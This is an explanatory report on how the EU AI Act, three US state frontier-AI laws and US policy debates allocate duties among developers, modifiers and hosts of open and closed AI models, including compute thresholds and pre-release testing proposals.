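The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train. Training a model with a billion weights typically takes about that many, so the rules cover fairly small models.

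Under the EU AI Act, a model's provider is whoever first supplies it on the EU market under their own name, even if they are based abroad and charge nothing. The provider's duties depend on whether the model is open and whether it poses "systemic risk". The Commission presumes systemic risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it can designate other models that are as capable as the most advanced ones.

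| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Either kind, with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the regulator | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for builders | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, for foreign developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

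These rules don't require providers of models below the systemic-risk threshold to test for dangerous capabilities, so the open-source exemption relieves developers of paperwork more than safety work. Builders who use an exempt model lose their right to documentation, but they can still get the weights, the architecture and a description of the model's capabilities and limitations, because the developer must publish these to qualify for the exemption.

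The developer must also let anyone use, change and pass on the model for free. A licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or requires companies with many users to get a separate licence. Proportionate safety restrictions are acceptable. It is unclear whether the GLM-5.3 licence qualifies, because it requires a security review for safety purposes but applies that requirement only to very large hosts.

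Developers of open models with systemic risk have the same duties as developers of closed ones, but some enforcement powers work less well on open models. For instance, the Commission can order a recall, but this does nothing about copies that people have already downloaded. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor after release. It encourages their developers to focus on safeguards before release and on warning builders about risks.

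Hosts have few duties under these rules. A developer that uploads a model to someone else's repository remains the provider, and the repository's owner does not become one. A company that later hosts the same model presumably doesn't either, because the model is already on the market. But if the developer's terms clearly exclude distribution in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the model's provider. A small European firm could then be responsible for a model it didn't train and whose training data it knows little about.

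### When a builder becomes a provider

A builder that modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, the Commission checks whether the modification used more than a third as much computing as the original model.

Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to the amount of data, so a builder would reach the one-third threshold by training the whole model on another 5 trillion tokens. A fine-tune on 150 billion tokens, probably more text than most companies own, would use 1% of the original compute, or 3% of the threshold.

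Experiments show that far smaller changes can affect safety. Seth and colleagues clearly weakened a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on 8,000 medical consultations. If each was 500 tokens long, the set totaled 4 million tokens, less than a millionth of the 5 trillion in the example.

The one-third threshold is only an indication, so the Commission could still treat a smaller fine-tune as a new model. But a loss of refusals doesn't obviously change what a model is capable of, and for a model without systemic risk, that loss might not count at all. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change systemic risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, which is hard to reconcile with experiments in which the same data affected different models unevenly.

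In *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, five compliance professionals make a related criticism (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025). They warn that the line may miss modifications that use little computing but substantially change a model's risks, and that builders may be unable to calculate the line because they don't know how much computing the developer used. For such builders, the Commission provides a fallback of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk. If the developer actually used 10²⁶ FLOP, the fallback is ten times stricter than the normal line. Endal and colleagues, some of whom sell compliance services, suggest that cautious companies document every modification, which costs little.

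A builder that crosses the threshold usually has to document only its own changes. But if the original model had systemic risk, the builder takes on all the systemic-risk duties for the new version.

Responsibility may fall differently when a company fine-tunes a model through a closed developer's service, because the Commission considers control over the weights an important factor in deciding who modified a model. A bank that fine-tunes GPT-4o through OpenAI never holds the weights, so OpenAI may remain responsible for the result. If the bank made the same small change to a downloaded copy of Qwen, probably nobody would have a provider's duties for the changed version.

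The bank would still have duties for its finished product. Since August 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to tell people they are talking to a machine. The Act also lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. High-risk uses carry much heavier requirements, but the Digital Omnibus amendment has postponed most of these until 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the amendment's eight main changes, and none of them alters the duties of model providers or the open-source exemption.

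One of the eight does depend on the safeguards in a finished product. From 2 December 2026, the EU bans systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The ban also covers systems that weren't designed to generate such images but foreseeably do because they lack reasonable safeguards. Unlike the one-third guideline, the ban applies regardless of how much computing anyone used.

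Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine model providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use formal powers if those fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The Office also supervises products made by the developer of the underlying model, while national authorities supervise most others, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. A fault in a product built on Qwen could therefore involve one regulator for the model and another for the product.

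### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois regulate developers of frontier models, which all three define as models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), which cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

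| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Annual revenue above which the full duties apply | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |

Every frontier developer must publish a basic report with each new model, including details such as the model's intended uses. Large developers (those above the revenue threshold) must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. In California, a large developer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to a California Legislature analysis.

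These laws leave out small builders and hosts. New York's does not treat companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models as frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California's has much the same effect, because it defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a frontier model and used enough computing on it. The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is less clear about a large modification by another company. Suppose one company trains an open model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a second trains it further with 3 × 10²⁵. The total exceeds California's threshold, but neither company has used that much alone, and a court could decide either way whether the first company's computing counts towards the second's. In the EU, the second company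 would normally be a provider, because it used more than a third as much computing as the original training.

The laws cover foreign developers if people in these states can use their models, but collecting a penalty from a Chinese company with no American assets would be difficult. A start-up with less than $500 million in revenue has only the lighter duties, even if its model is as capable as Anthropic's. SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so Alibaba couldn't avoid the full duties by putting Qwen in a small subsidiary.

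The state laws also fit open models less well than closed ones. California's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it, which the developer of an open model may never do. Large developers must also describe how they secure unreleased weights, a requirement that doesn't help once the weights are public.

These laws also don't cover most faults in deployed products. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm from a credit-risk assistant that discriminates against women falls far below that threshold, no matter who changed the model.

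California's lawmakers deliberately set high thresholds in SB 53 to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but accepted that such companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. An earlier version of the bill had a revenue threshold of $100 million and would have required audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The argument for sparing companies behind the frontier has weakened since the bill became law in September 2025, because by late 2026 the best open model was only about five months behind in hacking.

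### The dispute over Chinese open models

The US government has considered acting on Chinese models through trade and security powers. In 2025, officials discussed at least four measures, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026):

- putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would cut off American access without a licence;
- using supply-chain rules against Chinese open models;
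- publishing a security warning to discourage American companies from using them;
- allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.

Officials who feared harm to innovation stopped all four, but the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the idea. According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, the *New York Times* reported that senior officials then discussed sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. The same report describes OpenAI and Anthropic pressing for restrictions on Chinese rivals, while Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied against such restrictions. Anthropic denies ever seeking a ban on open models, but its denial doesn't rule out that it sought narrower restrictions.

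The hosting measure would have changed the division of duties most. Making hosts liable would give them a reason to watch for problems. But they might drop Chinese models, and some builders would then run the weights themselves without monitoring. Restrictions would also be expensive for companies that already use these models. The American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* reports that open models, some of them Chinese, handle about a quarter of AT&T's AI use, and that the company expects that share to reach 80%.

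The administration backed away from a ban and turned to making American models more competitive. In early August it was still undecided about Chinese models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). By November the discussion had narrowed to whether companies should disclose their use of Chinese models, without new restrictions. With disclosure, customers might learn whose model is in a product, but not whether the builder had weakened the model's safeguards.

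### Testing before release

The main alternative to restricting models by country is to test every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release, as Amodei and others have proposed. Özcan and colleagues suggest using the results to decide how open a release should be, from fully open for low-risk models to restricted access for more dangerous ones. They object that one company can now freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

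Enforcement abroad is the most obvious difficulty. An American law could require American repositories and hosts to refuse untested models, which would affect most businesses, but an attacker could still download the weights from a foreign site. Anthropic accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that this would require China's participation. Amodei thinks limited cooperation is possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

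Supporters would spare small developers the cost by exempting less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. That requires a way to decide which models are capable enough to be covered. Training compute is easy to measure, but relying on it can miss a capable model trained with little compute. A short screening test would be more accurate, and the computing for it need not cost much. At the advertised price, GLM-5.2's ten attempts on AISI's simulated network would cost about $460. Thorough tests of what an attacker could turn an open model into, like OpenAI's for gpt-oss, are much more expensive.

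A test at release also can't cover every later change to a model. Z.AI made GLM-5.3 much better at hacking than GLM-5.2 through fine-tuning alone. If another company had done the same with the downloaded weights, a law that applied only to the original developer would not have covered it. Extending the law to every modification would burden thousands of builders, so a workable law might cover only those who train a model for a dangerous skill or publish a much more capable derivative.

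*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that the US government promise developers tens of billions of dollars for American open models that meet set standards of performance and safety, to be paid only on delivery. This avoids the problem of enforcing rules abroad, because builders in other countries could choose the safer models voluntarily. But it would do little to stop attackers, who could choose whichever model had the weakest safeguards.

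### How the rules may shift the market

The EU's exemption gives developers a small reason to publish weaker models but none to publish the strongest ones. The one-third guideline lowers the compliance costs of building on any open model, because ordinary fine-tuning brings no new model-level duties. If closed developers are held responsible for what customers do through their fine-tuning services, they may restrict those services or charge more, which would push some builders towards open weights.

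The American state laws mostly add costs for the largest developers, many of which sell closed models. Those costs are probably too small to change many builders' choices, and Illinois's audits could attract corporate customers who want proof that a supplier is careful. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that leaving open models out of the federal government's review could help Chinese developers, although the review is voluntary.

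A ban on Chinese models would have moved American builders towards closed models and the smaller number of American open ones. Mandatory testing might also favour closed models at the frontier, even under identical rules, because a closed developer can pass by adding filters and monitoring that an open developer can't enforce. But if governments could enforce the tests only at home, foreign open models would gain an advantage.

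There is little evidence yet of how these rules affect safety. As of early December 2026, California's law has been in force for eleven months, the Commission has been able to fine model providers for four months, and the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect. From 2027, California will publish a yearly summary of the critical incidents it has reviewed. The summary will be anonymized, so it may not show whether the models involved were open or closed, or whether anyone had modified them.
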